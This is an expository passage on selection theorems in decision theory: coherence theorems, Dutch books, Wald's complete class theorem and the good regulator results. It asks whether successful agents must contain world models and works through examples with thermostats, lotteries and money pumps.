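# Coherence Theorems, the Good Regulator Theorem and the Causal Good Regulator Theorem: Do Successful Agents Need Internal Models?

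## What is a selection theorem, and what counts as a model?

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about what kind of agent lasts when selection favours success across a broad class of environments. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them towards some end, such as an animal, a trading firm or a heating controller. Three results are often called selection theorems: the coherence theorems of decision theory, the good regulator theorem that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, and the causal good regulator theorem of Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. People cite them to support the claim that a successful agent must contain a model of its world.

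A thermostat suggests that a system can succeed reliably without representing its world. It can keep a room at 20 degrees for years using a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks a circuit, and no part of it stands for the walls, the weather or the boiler. But a conventional chess program seems to need a representation. To reject a capture because the line of play that follows would lose a rook, it has to compute positions that are not yet on the board, and it is hard to see how it could do so without storing the position and the rules in some form.

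Robotics and AI researchers have also had this dispute. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action without explicit representations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that agents do need such a model, at least if they can pursue many different goals over several steps.

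### Wentworth's programme

The term "selection theorem" comes from John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher. His LessWrong post *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) defines it as a result that gives some information about which "agent type signatures" selection will favour across a broad class of environments. The selection process may be natural selection, the training of a machine-learning system, or a market in which unprofitable traders go bankrupt.

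In programming, a function's "type signature" specifies the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (adamk, 2022) gives the example of "add 1" and "multiply by 2", which are different functions with the same signature because both turn a number into a number. An agent's type signature describes what its goals and world model are made of and how they connect. Wentworth divides it into representation (which data structures stand for the agent's components), interfaces (what passes between the components, and between them and the environment) and embedding (how this abstract description relates to the cells, circuits or code that implement the agent).

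Some imaginary cleaning robots from a post by adamk make this more concrete. One robot prefers a polished floor until it has one and then prefers a bare floor, so it applies and strips polish forever. A comment on the post corrects the diagnosis of this fault. According to the comment, a sound robot's goal component assigns a number to each state of the room, and the robot acts to raise that number. The faulty robot may instead map each state directly to an action or a preferred next state, so its preferences can be circular. The same robot's world model is just its current camera image, so if a photograph of another room is held in front of the camera, the robot behaves as if it had moved there. Another robot has a defective interface that sends its motors English phrases instead of commands, so it stands beside the mop repeating "pick up mop".

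Whether a signature is good depends on the environment. adamk points out that a camera image would work well as a world model for playing Pac-Man, since the screen shows everything a player needs. The "broad class of environments" in the definition matters because selection can only favour distinctions that affect success in those environments. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this explicit for a newer group of selection theorems, in which different families of tasks select for different internal structure. The paper also separates what is sufficient for success from what success requires. Classical control theory had shown that an optimal controller can work from a running estimate of its environment's state, which leaves open whether a controller could do equally well without one. Only a result about what success requires would settle the dispute over the thermostat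 and the chess program.

### Policies, utilities, dominance and regret

The theorems share a few terms, which a single decision with invented figures can illustrate. Each night a heating controller either runs the boiler or leaves it off. The night is cold with probability 0.7 and mild with probability 0.3. Utility is a number that measures how good each outcome is for the household.

- A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, for everything it may have observed. "Run the boiler if the outdoor thermometer shows a cold night" is a policy, and so is "always run it".
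- *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Always running the boiler yields 10 on a cold night and 4 on a mild one, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2.
- A *dominated strategy* is one to which some available alternative is at least as good in every case and better in some case. Buying a weather forecast and then ignoring it costs one unit of utility on every night, so always running the boiler without the forecast dominates it.
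- *Regret* is the shortfall of a policy's performance from that of the best available policy. The best policy here follows the thermometer and scores 10, so the regret of always running the boiler is 1.8.

| Policy | Cold night | Mild night | Expected utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the thermometer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Always run the boiler | 10 | 4 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Never run the boiler | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
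| Always run it, and buy a forecast but ignore it | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

If the thermometer breaks, the top row disappears. Always running the boiler does better on one kind of night and never running it does better on the other, so neither policy dominates, and choosing between them now requires probabilities. The regret of always running the boiler also falls to zero, although the policy performs exactly as before. Regret depends on what else the agent could have done, so a low figure means little unless we know which alternatives and environments the comparison included.

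Richens and Everitt measure regret as the plain difference in expected utility, while Nayebi divides that difference by the best achievable score, so a regret of 1.8 becomes 0.18 when the best score is 10. Wentworth remarks in the discussion under the post that "non-dominated" is a synonym for Pareto optimal, the economists' term for an option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. In the coherence theorems, the respects are the different ways the world might turn out. Accepting a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, is one example of a dominated choice.

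### As-if, recoverable and internal models

The claim that a successful agent must have a model can mean at least three things, and a result that supports one may not support the others.

An *as-if model* consists of beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute to an agent, whatever happens inside it. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes how to predict behaviour by attributing beliefs. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This works on a chess computer, which will not take the knight because it "knows" that it would lose a rook. It also works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett thought that a system is a believer in the full sense if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and he declined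 to distinguish real beliefs from convenient fictions.

As-if models are easy to attribute. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because the attribution gives us no predictive power that we lacked before. Richens and colleagues raise a related difficulty about the representation theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives beliefs and utilities from an agent's preferences. An observer may be able to fit a world model and a utility function to an agent that picks its actions at random, because any choice is a best choice if every outcome is equally good. Such a fit is not evidence that the agent has learned anything about its environment.

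A *recoverable model* is a description of the environment that can be computed from the agent's policy. The description must be at least approximately true of the environment, which is a much stronger requirement than consistency. An ordinary thermostat has an as-if model but not a recoverable one. Its whole policy is "on below 20 degrees, off above", whether it is in a draughty barn or a sealed flat, so nobody could compute from that policy how fast the room warms or cools. Dennett observes that the same control mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

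A slightly better device does have a model. Suppose an installer wants a well-insulated room to reach 20 degrees at seven in the morning without wasting fuel, and stores a list of starting times in the controller: 4:00 if the room is at 14 degrees, 4:30 if it is at 15, 5:00 if it is at 16, and so on. Anyone who knows the goal, and knows that the controller achieves it, can compute from the list that the boiler warms this room by two degrees an hour. The inference requires knowing both. In a house that warms at a different rate, the same list would miss the goal, and the rate computed from it would be wrong.

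An *internal model* is a part of the agent's state or structure that represents the environment and that the agent uses to choose actions. The controller with the list has no separate part that represents the warming rate, and it never calculates with that rate, because the installer did the calculations beforehand. If the list as a whole counted as a representation, almost any stored policy that works would count as an internal model, and the claim that successful agents contain models would lose most of its interest.

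An agent can also use a model that its behaviour doesn't reveal. A controller might simulate the house accurately every midnight and start the boiler at once if the simulated room is below 20 degrees at seven. If it starts the boiler at midnight all winter, an observer who sees only its choices cannot compute the warming rate, even though the simulation contains it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that something similar can happen with real agents, because planning errors can prevent a method that looks only at behaviour from detecting knowledge that might be found by examining the network's internal activity.

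Some known systems have modest internal models. The bacterium *E. coli* has a molecule on its surface whose phosphate level stays high while the surrounding sugar concentration is rising and low while it is falling. Wentworth explains in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, that the cell keeps swimming when the level is high and tumbles off in a random direction when it is low. A state inside the cell therefore tracks something outside it and guides what the cell does. Richens and Everitt cite a richer case, a neural network that researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

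Some definitions of a model exclude even these examples. Richens and colleagues reserve "world model" for something that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. A representation of the environment's present state need not do this, so the bending strip in a thermostat, which tracks the temperature, is not a world model by their standard. Dennett saw a gradual scale, with "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into a system that really represents the world. As a device gains more ways of sensing and more things to do, it would work unchanged in fewer other environments, and its internal states become harder to interpret as being about anything else. This is an informal version of the idea behind selection theorems, that broad competence narrows down what an agent must contain. Dennett held that beliefs and desires capture a real pattern in behaviour, but that this does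 not establish that a matching pattern exists in the brain. He thought the reasons for expecting one were good but not overwhelming.

### From a theorem to a claim about real agents

In the original post, Wentworth says that a selection theorem need not talk directly about selection, and gives the coherence theorems as an example. They show that any strategy lacking a certain form is dominated by another strategy. To get a claim about selection, we have to add the expectation that the dominating strategy will win out, all else being equal.

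An argument about actual animals, firms or AI systems therefore has two steps. The first is a theorem that successful agents, in a sense the theorem defines, have some property P. The second is a reason to think that evolution, training or markets produce agents that are successful in that sense. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on Wentworth's post that coherence arguments are about "good" agents, and become selection arguments once something selects for good agents. His example was evolution, which plausibly does so by weeding out creatures that waste resources for no gain.

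Either step can fail while the other holds. Wentworth's favourite counterexample is a financial market, which he explains in the AXRP interview may have no utility function even if it is so efficient that nobody can extract free money from it. Selection has worked in this case, but the theorem's assumptions do not fit the market. He also attributes humans' failure to behave like utility maximisers to assumptions in the existing theorems that are too strong. The step from theorem to world fails when selection stops at agents that are good enough but not optimal. A theorem about optimal agents then does not apply, though one that allows some regret may.

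### The three theorems

In Wentworth's formulation, the coherence theorems show that any non-dominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. This equivalence is only in behaviour, so the theorems yield an as-if model. Conant and Ashby titled their paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is a system whose actions are meant to keep some outcome steady despite disturbances. On Richens and Everitt's reading, Conant and Ashby proved only that some optimal regulator acts as a deterministic function of the system's state. Richens and Everitt's own theorem concerns a recoverable model. They proved that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, if an agent keeps its regret low across a large set of changes to its environment, one can compute an approximate model of what causes what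 in that environment from the agent's policy.

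## What do the coherence theorems prove?

Writers on AI safety use the term "coherence theorems" for several theorems that mathematicians, statisticians and philosophers developed between the 1920s and the 1950s for other purposes. The usual summary is that an agent must either behave as an expected utility maximiser or risk pursuing dominated strategies, but EJT argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the cited theorems states this.

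Four results matter most here. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from rankings of lotteries, and Savage from rankings of actions. The Dutch book theorem concerns betting prices, and Wald's complete class theorem concerns rules for acting on evidence. We need to know what each theorem assumes, because a probability included in the assumptions is not evidence about what the agent believes.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: utilities from lotteries

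In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about an agent that ranks lotteries from worse to better. A lottery here is a list of possible outcomes with a stated probability for each.

A ranking of sure outcomes is not enough to compare gambles by their averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two even gambles, one between prizes numbered 2 and 4 and another between prizes numbered 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5. But if the numbers record only the order of the prizes, we could replace the 5 with 10. The averages would then be 3 and 5, which reverses the comparison even though the agent's preferences haven't changed.

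Lotteries solve this problem by measuring how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale that runs from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1.

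This method assumes that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced the assumption with four axioms about the ranking itself:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other. It may rank them equally.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A.
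- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, the agent is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C.
- *Independence*: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, it ranks "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as high as "A with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p.

They proved that a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if it orders them by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique up to the choice of zero point and scale. Assigning utilities of 1 to Amsterdam, 4 to Bangkok and 5 to Cardiff, for example, would leave every comparison between lotteries unchanged.

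The proof translates every lottery into a lottery over the best and worst outcomes. Continuity guarantees that each outcome has an equivalent of this kind, as Bangkok does in the example. Independence then lets us substitute the equivalent for the outcome in any larger lottery without changing that lottery's rank. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam becomes a 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. A traveller who satisfies the axioms must therefore rank it below a lottery with a 0.4 chance of Cardiff. Once every lottery is in this form, the agent only has to compare chances of the best outcome, and each of those chances is the expected utility of its lottery. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives computer-checked proofs that the utility function exists and is unique in this sense.

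The mathematics is therefore sound, but a given agent may or may not satisfy the axioms. Someone who would refuse any chance of death, however small, in return for ten dollars seems to violate continuity. Yet the same person would probably cross a road, at some risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence is harder to defend against a case that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. An organiser draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the lotteries pay as follows.

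| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, because lottery 2 is certain, and lottery 3 to lottery 4, because the prize is bigger and the risk is high either way. No utility function fits both choices. Lotteries 1 and 2 pay the same on the last 66 tickets, so preferring lottery 2 means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0). Lotteries 3 and 4 also pay the same on those tickets, so preferring lottery 3 means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is less than that sum. People who choose this way don't seem obviously foolish, and the theorem doesn't show that they lose anything by it.

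The theorem's main limitation for the question of world models is that the probabilities in the lotteries are given. We can use it to work out how much the traveller likes Bangkok, but not what the traveller believes, because the chance of 3/4 was part of the lottery's description. Taken alone, then, the theorem does not yield even an as-if model of the world.

### The money pump

Dominated strategies do not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. People connect the two through money-pump arguments, which are meant to show that an agent violating one of the theorem's axioms can end up paying for something it could have kept for free.

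The best-known case concerns cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C because in each case the extra prestige is worth the small loss of pay. But the pay gap between A and C is large enough to outweigh prestige, so the academic also prefers C to A. The dean exchanges A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. The academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the exchanges.

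This version works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. Suppose the academic knows in advance that there will be exactly three offers and, for simplicity, that only the last exchange carries a fee. At the last offer, the academic would pay to exchange B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to A minus the fee, and the academic prefers C to that. So the academic makes the first exchange, declines the second and keeps C without paying anything.

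Gustafsson's reply is to change the order of the offers. The academic again starts with A and knows the whole sequence:

1. Pay a small fee now, keep A, and receive no more offers.
2. If the academic declines, exchange A for B, and receive no more offers.
3. If the academic declines again, exchange A for C.

Declining all three offers would leave the academic with A and no fee to pay. But at the third offer the academic would take C, which makes the second offer a choice between B and C. The academic would take B there, so the first offer is a choice between B and A minus a fee. If the fee is small enough, the academic prefers to pay it. This time, the academic pays because of looking ahead. Gustafsson grants that paying is sensible given the preferences, but blames the cycle in them for preventing the academic from keeping A for free.

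Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump covers only cycles of strict preference, but the transitivity axiom also rules out other patterns. For example, someone might be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but strictly prefer A to C. This violates transitivity, but a person who is indifferent between two options has no reason to pay to exchange one for the other. Mongin discusses an extension by Gustafsson that replaces the three options with lotteries and then appeals to a dominance principle.

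Money-pump arguments also depend on assumptions about how agents make a sequence of choices. One is that only the options still available should affect a choice, so an agent should ignore those it has turned down. Gustafsson defends such assumptions and gives money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. EJT replies that an argument with contestable assumptions is not a theorem, and the argument for completeness is the most disputed.

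### Savage: probabilities and utilities together

Most decisions do not come with known probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has to judge the weather, and even good regional records don't determine the chances for a particular day. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers such cases. It starts from a ranking of *acts*, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella assigns a wet walk to rain and a very comfortable one to dry weather.

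Savage's central idea was that we can find out what people believe by seeing what they would rather bet on. If someone would rather win a prize on heads than win the same prize on tails, it is natural to conclude that they think heads more likely. His six axioms make this inference work in general:

- The agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some event, that shared outcome makes no difference to how the agent ranks them. This is the *sure-thing principle*, and it does the work that independence does for lotteries.
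- The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whatever the state of the world.
- The size of the prize does not affect which of two events the agent would rather bet on.
- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
- The states divide finely enough that changing an act's outcome in any one small part of them does not overturn a strict preference.

From these axioms, Savage derived a unique probability for every event and a utility function that is unique up to zero point and scale. The agent ranks acts by the expected utility calculated from these probabilities and utilities.

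The last axiom turns comparisons into numbers. Suppose a caretaker regards all 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses as equally likely. The caretaker would rather stake a prize on a mild night than on any 307 of those results, but would prefer any 308 of them to a mild night. The caretaker's probability for a mild night then lies between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, which is very close to 0.3. More tosses would narrow the range. Once every event has a probability, acts can be treated as lotteries, so Savage could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to obtain the utilities.

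This result is much stronger for our purposes because it yields beliefs about the world as well as desires. The beliefs are still only part of an as-if model, but the axiom against total indifference prevents an observer from fitting beliefs to an agent by treating every outcome as equally good.

However, Savage's set-up already requires someone to divide the world into states, which the agent cannot influence, and outcomes, which the agent cares about. If the agent is a smoker deciding whether to quit, lifespan cannot be a state, because smoking affects it, so the modeller has to use something like the smoker's bodily susceptibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the modeller must then already know which things the smoker considers independent of smoking. The modeller therefore needs to know some of the smoker's beliefs in advance, although the theorem was supposed to derive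 beliefs from preferences.

The agent must also rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones. Lemonade is better on a hot weekend than on a cold one, so we have to describe the outcome as "lemonade in hot weather" to keep the ranking of outcomes the same in every state. But then the agent must rank an act that delivers lemonade in hot weather when the weekend is cold.

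*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* explains that the probabilities are unique only if we also assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state, which Savage's axioms do not imply. The axioms require outcomes to keep the same order across states, but their values could still be larger in some states than in others. Without the assumption, the household's choices about the boiler fit other probabilities too. For example, we can lower the probability of a cold night from 0.7 to 0.5 if we also multiply every utility on a cold night by 1.4 and every utility on a mild night by 0.6. Always running the boiler still has an expected utility of 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 8.2, and never running it still has 3. Similar rescaling works for every act and any probability strictly between 0 and 1. The household's choices fix only the product of probability and utility, and Savage's theorem separates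 the two by assuming that the night's weather does not itself change how much an outcome is worth.

The uniqueness of the probabilities depends on Savage's framework. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a rival theory that does not separate acts, states and outcomes. This removes the absurd acts and lets agents describe decisions as they see them. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem in the 1960s, but in Jeffrey's theory the same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ even on which of two events is more likely.

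Savage's theorem rests on axioms, and neither exploitation nor loss appears in it. Savage did appeal to dominance in arguing for the axioms. Baccelli and Hartmann note in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that he introduced the sure-thing principle as an informal dominance condition, to motivate the axioms about shared outcomes and about ranking outcomes in the same order in every state.

### Dutch books: prices that guarantee a loss

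The Dutch book theorem connects probability directly to loss. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. The theorem concerns the prices at which someone will bet. If a person regards 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, then 0.60 is that person's *betting quotient* for rain.

Suppose the same person would also pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it does not rain. A bookmaker sells this person both tickets.

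| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket, bought for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| No-rain ticket, bought for 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Total | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The buyer pays 1.20 for two tickets that together pay 1, losing 0.20 whether or not it rains, so buying neither ticket dominates buying both. Yet each purchase looks fair by the buyer's probabilities. For the rain ticket, the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.

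The theorem generalises the example. If a person's betting quotients violate the axioms of probability, there is a set of bets at those quotients that guarantees a loss. The proof takes each axiom in turn, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out:

- *No probability is negative.* Someone with a quotient of −0.10 for rain would pay a bookmaker 0.10 to take a rain ticket, and would then owe another 1 if it rained.
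- *A certain truth has probability 1.* Someone with a quotient of 0.90 for a certain truth would sell a ticket on it for 0.90 and then have to pay out 1.
- *Probabilities of incompatible events add up.* Take quotients of 0.30 for "only rain", 0.20 for "only snow" and 0.40 for "exactly one of the two". The bookmaker sells the first two tickets for 0.50 and buys the third for 0.40. The payouts cancel in every case, and the other party has lost 0.10.

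Avoiding a guaranteed loss would be a poor reason to obey the axioms if people who obeyed them could also face one. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, which states that if the quotients satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. When the quotients are used as probabilities, each bet has an expected gain of zero, and so does any finite set of bets. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain, so no such set exists. For example, with quotients of 0.60 for rain and 0.40 for no rain, the two tickets together cost 1 and pay 1 whether or not it rains.

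The theorem supports a claim about beliefs only if we assume that degrees of belief match betting quotients, that the person will take either side of a bet at those prices, and that gains and losses are measured in units whose value doesn't depend on how much the person already has. A person can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek noticed that incoherent quotients also allow a guaranteed gain. Someone who sold the two tickets at 0.60 each would be certain to make 0.20. To fix this, Hájek assumed that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Someone whose quotients obey the axioms would then also accept a sure gain if anyone offered it, so the chance of a sure gain is no longer an advantage of incoherence.

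Uncertainty about mathematics creates another difficulty. If a proposition is a logical truth, any betting quotient below 1 exposes a person to a sure loss. But someone who has not seen it proved may have good reason to be only half confident that it is true.

Even if we accept all the assumptions, coherent beliefs can be inaccurate. A desert resident who prices rain tomorrow at 0.99 and no rain at 0.01 is safe from a Dutch book, because the bets will probably lose money but are not certain to. The theorem restricts how a person's beliefs about rain fit together, but doesn't require them to match the weather. It also doesn't restrict what the person wants, so at most it provides the probabilities of an expected utility maximiser, not the utilities.

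### Wald: undominated rules and the beliefs that fit them

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to the claim that avoiding dominated strategies means acting on probabilities. Wald, a statistician, studied decisions such as whether to accept a batch of manufactured goods after inspecting a sample. His *decision functions* are policies in the sense used so far.

Consider a caretaker who has to guess each evening whether the night will be cold or mild. A sensor gives the right answer 80% of the time on cold nights and 80% of the time on mild ones. A wrong guess costs 1 and a right guess costs nothing. There are four rules that do not involve chance, with these expected losses:

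| Rule | Loss if cold | Loss if mild |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the sensor | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always guess cold | 0 | 1 |
| Always guess mild | 1 | 0 |
| Guess the opposite of the sensor | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Guessing the opposite is dominated, because following the sensor has a lower expected loss on both kinds of night. None of the other three rules dominates another. Mixed rules can also be dominated. Tossing a coin between "always cold" and "always mild" has an expected loss of 0.5 on either kind of night, so following the sensor dominates it.

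Now suppose that the caretaker has a prior, the probability p they assign to a cold night before looking at the sensor. Following the sensor has an average loss of 0.2 for every p. The average loss is 1 − p for always guessing cold and p for always guessing mild. Following the sensor is therefore at least as good as both constant guesses when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. The caretaker should ignore the sensor and guess cold when p is above 0.8, and guess mild when p is below 0.2. Guessing the opposite of what the sensor indicates has an average loss of 0.8 for every p, so it is not optimal for any prior.

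We can get the same limits from the caretaker's beliefs after reading the sensor. With a prior of 0.25, a "cold" reading raises the probability of a cold night to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.15), or about 0.57, so the caretaker should guess cold. With a prior of 0.1, the same reading raises it only to about 0.31, so mild is still the better guess.

In this example, every undominated rule, including the undominated mixtures, is optimal for some prior. A caretaker who sometimes follows the sensor and sometimes guesses cold regardless behaves optimally if p is exactly 0.8, where the two rules tie. Wald proved that this pattern is very general. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald 1947) showed that, under weak conditions, if a rule is not optimal for any prior, some rule that is optimal for a prior does at least as well in every state. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald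 1950) gave a fuller version, which says that among rules with bounded expected loss, any rule that is neither optimal for a prior nor a limiting case is dominated by a rule that is one or the other. In a limiting case, a sequence of priors brings the rule as close to optimal as we like, even if no single prior makes it exactly optimal. Under one further assumption, the limiting cases are unnecessary.

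Wald's proof uses game theory. It starts with a rule that is not optimal for any prior, even as a limiting case, such as guessing the opposite of the sensor. Every rule's score in each state is how much more it loses there than this original rule, so the original scores 0 everywhere. The next step is to find the rule whose worst score is lowest. Its worst score can't be above 0, because the original scores 0, so it does at least as well as the original in every state. In the example, this new rule is to follow the sensor, which scores −0.6 on both kinds of night. Wald had already shown that a rule chosen this way is optimal for some prior, at least as a limiting case. The original rule is not, so their losses must differ in some state, and there the new rule does better.

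The converse can fail. A rule that is optimal for a prior can still be dominated if the prior gives some state zero probability, because the average then ignores how badly the rule does in that state. If there are finitely many states and the prior gives each one positive probability, a rule that is optimal for that prior cannot be dominated.

The theorem is weaker evidence for beliefs than it may seem. An observer who sees that the caretaker always follows the sensor can attribute a prior of 0.25 or 0.75 equally well, although the first treats a cold night as unlikely and the second treats it as likely. Adding a second independent sensor of the same kind would narrow the range, because the sensors would sometimes disagree and the caretaker would then have to rely on the prior. Guessing cold whenever the sensors disagree, and otherwise following them, is optimal only for priors between 0.5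 and about 0.94. From this behavior, an observer could tell which kind of night the caretaker treats as more likely, but still not by how much.

Wald did not treat the prior as the statistician's belief. He thought that in many problems we cannot assume a prior exists, and that where one does, it is usually unknown. He discussed rules that are optimal for a prior mainly because they helped him prove his results about undominated rules.

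The theorem takes as given the sensor's accuracy, which is the part of the example that describes how the world works. Statisticians call such figures *likelihoods*, the probabilities of each observation in each state. If the sensor were right only 20% of the time, guessing the opposite would be the good rule and following the sensor would be dominated. So an observer who knows that the caretaker's rule is undominated, and that accuracy is the same on both kinds of night, can infer that the sensor is right at least half the time. The observer can therefore recover a small part of a model, but not the figure of 80%. Wald's theorem also takes the losses as given. Since they are numbers, the caretaker's preferences are complete and transitive from the start, as EJT points out.

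The table lists each theorem's conclusions and assumptions. "Axioms" marks theorems that assume conditions on preferences, and "dominance" marks theorems about avoiding dominated strategies.

| Result | Taken as given | Derives probabilities? | Derives utilities? | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Probabilities of outcomes in each lottery | No | Yes, up to zero point and scale | Axioms |
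| Savage | States, outcomes and a ranking of all acts | Yes, unique if the state does not affect utility | Yes, up to zero point and scale | Axioms |
| Dutch book theorem and converse | Betting prices and the value of money | Yes, in that the prices must obey the probability axioms | No | Dominance |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Likelihoods and losses | A prior, often one of many that fit | No | Dominance |

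## Does avoiding dominated strategies force an agent to maximise expected utility?

Many writers on AI safety defend the usual summary of the coherence theorems, which is that an agent must behave as an expected utility maximiser if it never pursues dominated strategies. If they are right, every agent that avoids dominated strategies has at least an as-if model, because an expected utility maximiser acts on probabilities.

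### The case for the claim

The best-known defence is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. He starts from cases in which someone plainly wastes something they want, and asks what conditions their choices must meet to avoid the waste.

Suppose Robert runs a hospital with $100 million to spend. He wants to save as many lives as possible and doesn't care about money for its own sake. He spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down dialysis machines that each cost $100,000 and save three lives. Ten machines would cost as much as the transplant and save 30 people. To avoid such waste, Robert has to fund the options that cost less than a certain amount per life and refuse those that cost more, at least where the options are small compared with his budget. His choices then look as if he has put a price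 on a life, even if he finds the idea offensive and has never thought of a number. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000 and meets nothing in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

The argument extends to people who want several things. Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades all eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and an orange, so she has lost three apples for nothing. No exchange rate justifies all her trades, since the first makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples and the second only if it is worth at most two.

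Yudkowsky adapts Allais's case for choices under uncertainty. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss, where heads pays nothing and tails lets the player continue. A switch selects the gamble and starts at $1 million. Before the toss, someone with these preferences pays a penny to move the switch to $5 million. If the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move it back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved them two cents. But as with the academic's contracts, someone who foresees the second payment can decline to make the first.

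Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that these are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and cites Wald's complete class theorem as the actual theorem. Many different kinds of waste seem to disappear only when an agent weighs consistent utilities by consistent probabilities, and Yudkowsky thinks no rival account of choice has comparable support. A more modest claim about AI is that a system far more capable than we are would look coherent to us. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but we would not be able to spot the system's remaining mistakes.

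### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, argues in his 2023 critique that each of the cited theorems either assumes completeness or, like the Dutch book theorem, does not imply expected utility maximisation. Thornley traces the mistaken summary of these theorems to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who claimed to derive expected utility maximisation from a lack of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness.

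An agent that faces two options has to do something, but that doesn't make its preferences complete, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone choosing between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills is indifferent, and will prefer whichever pot we add a dollar to. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg probably won't give them one. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent it, because if the egg and the album had equal utility, the person would have to prefer the egg with a dollar to the album.

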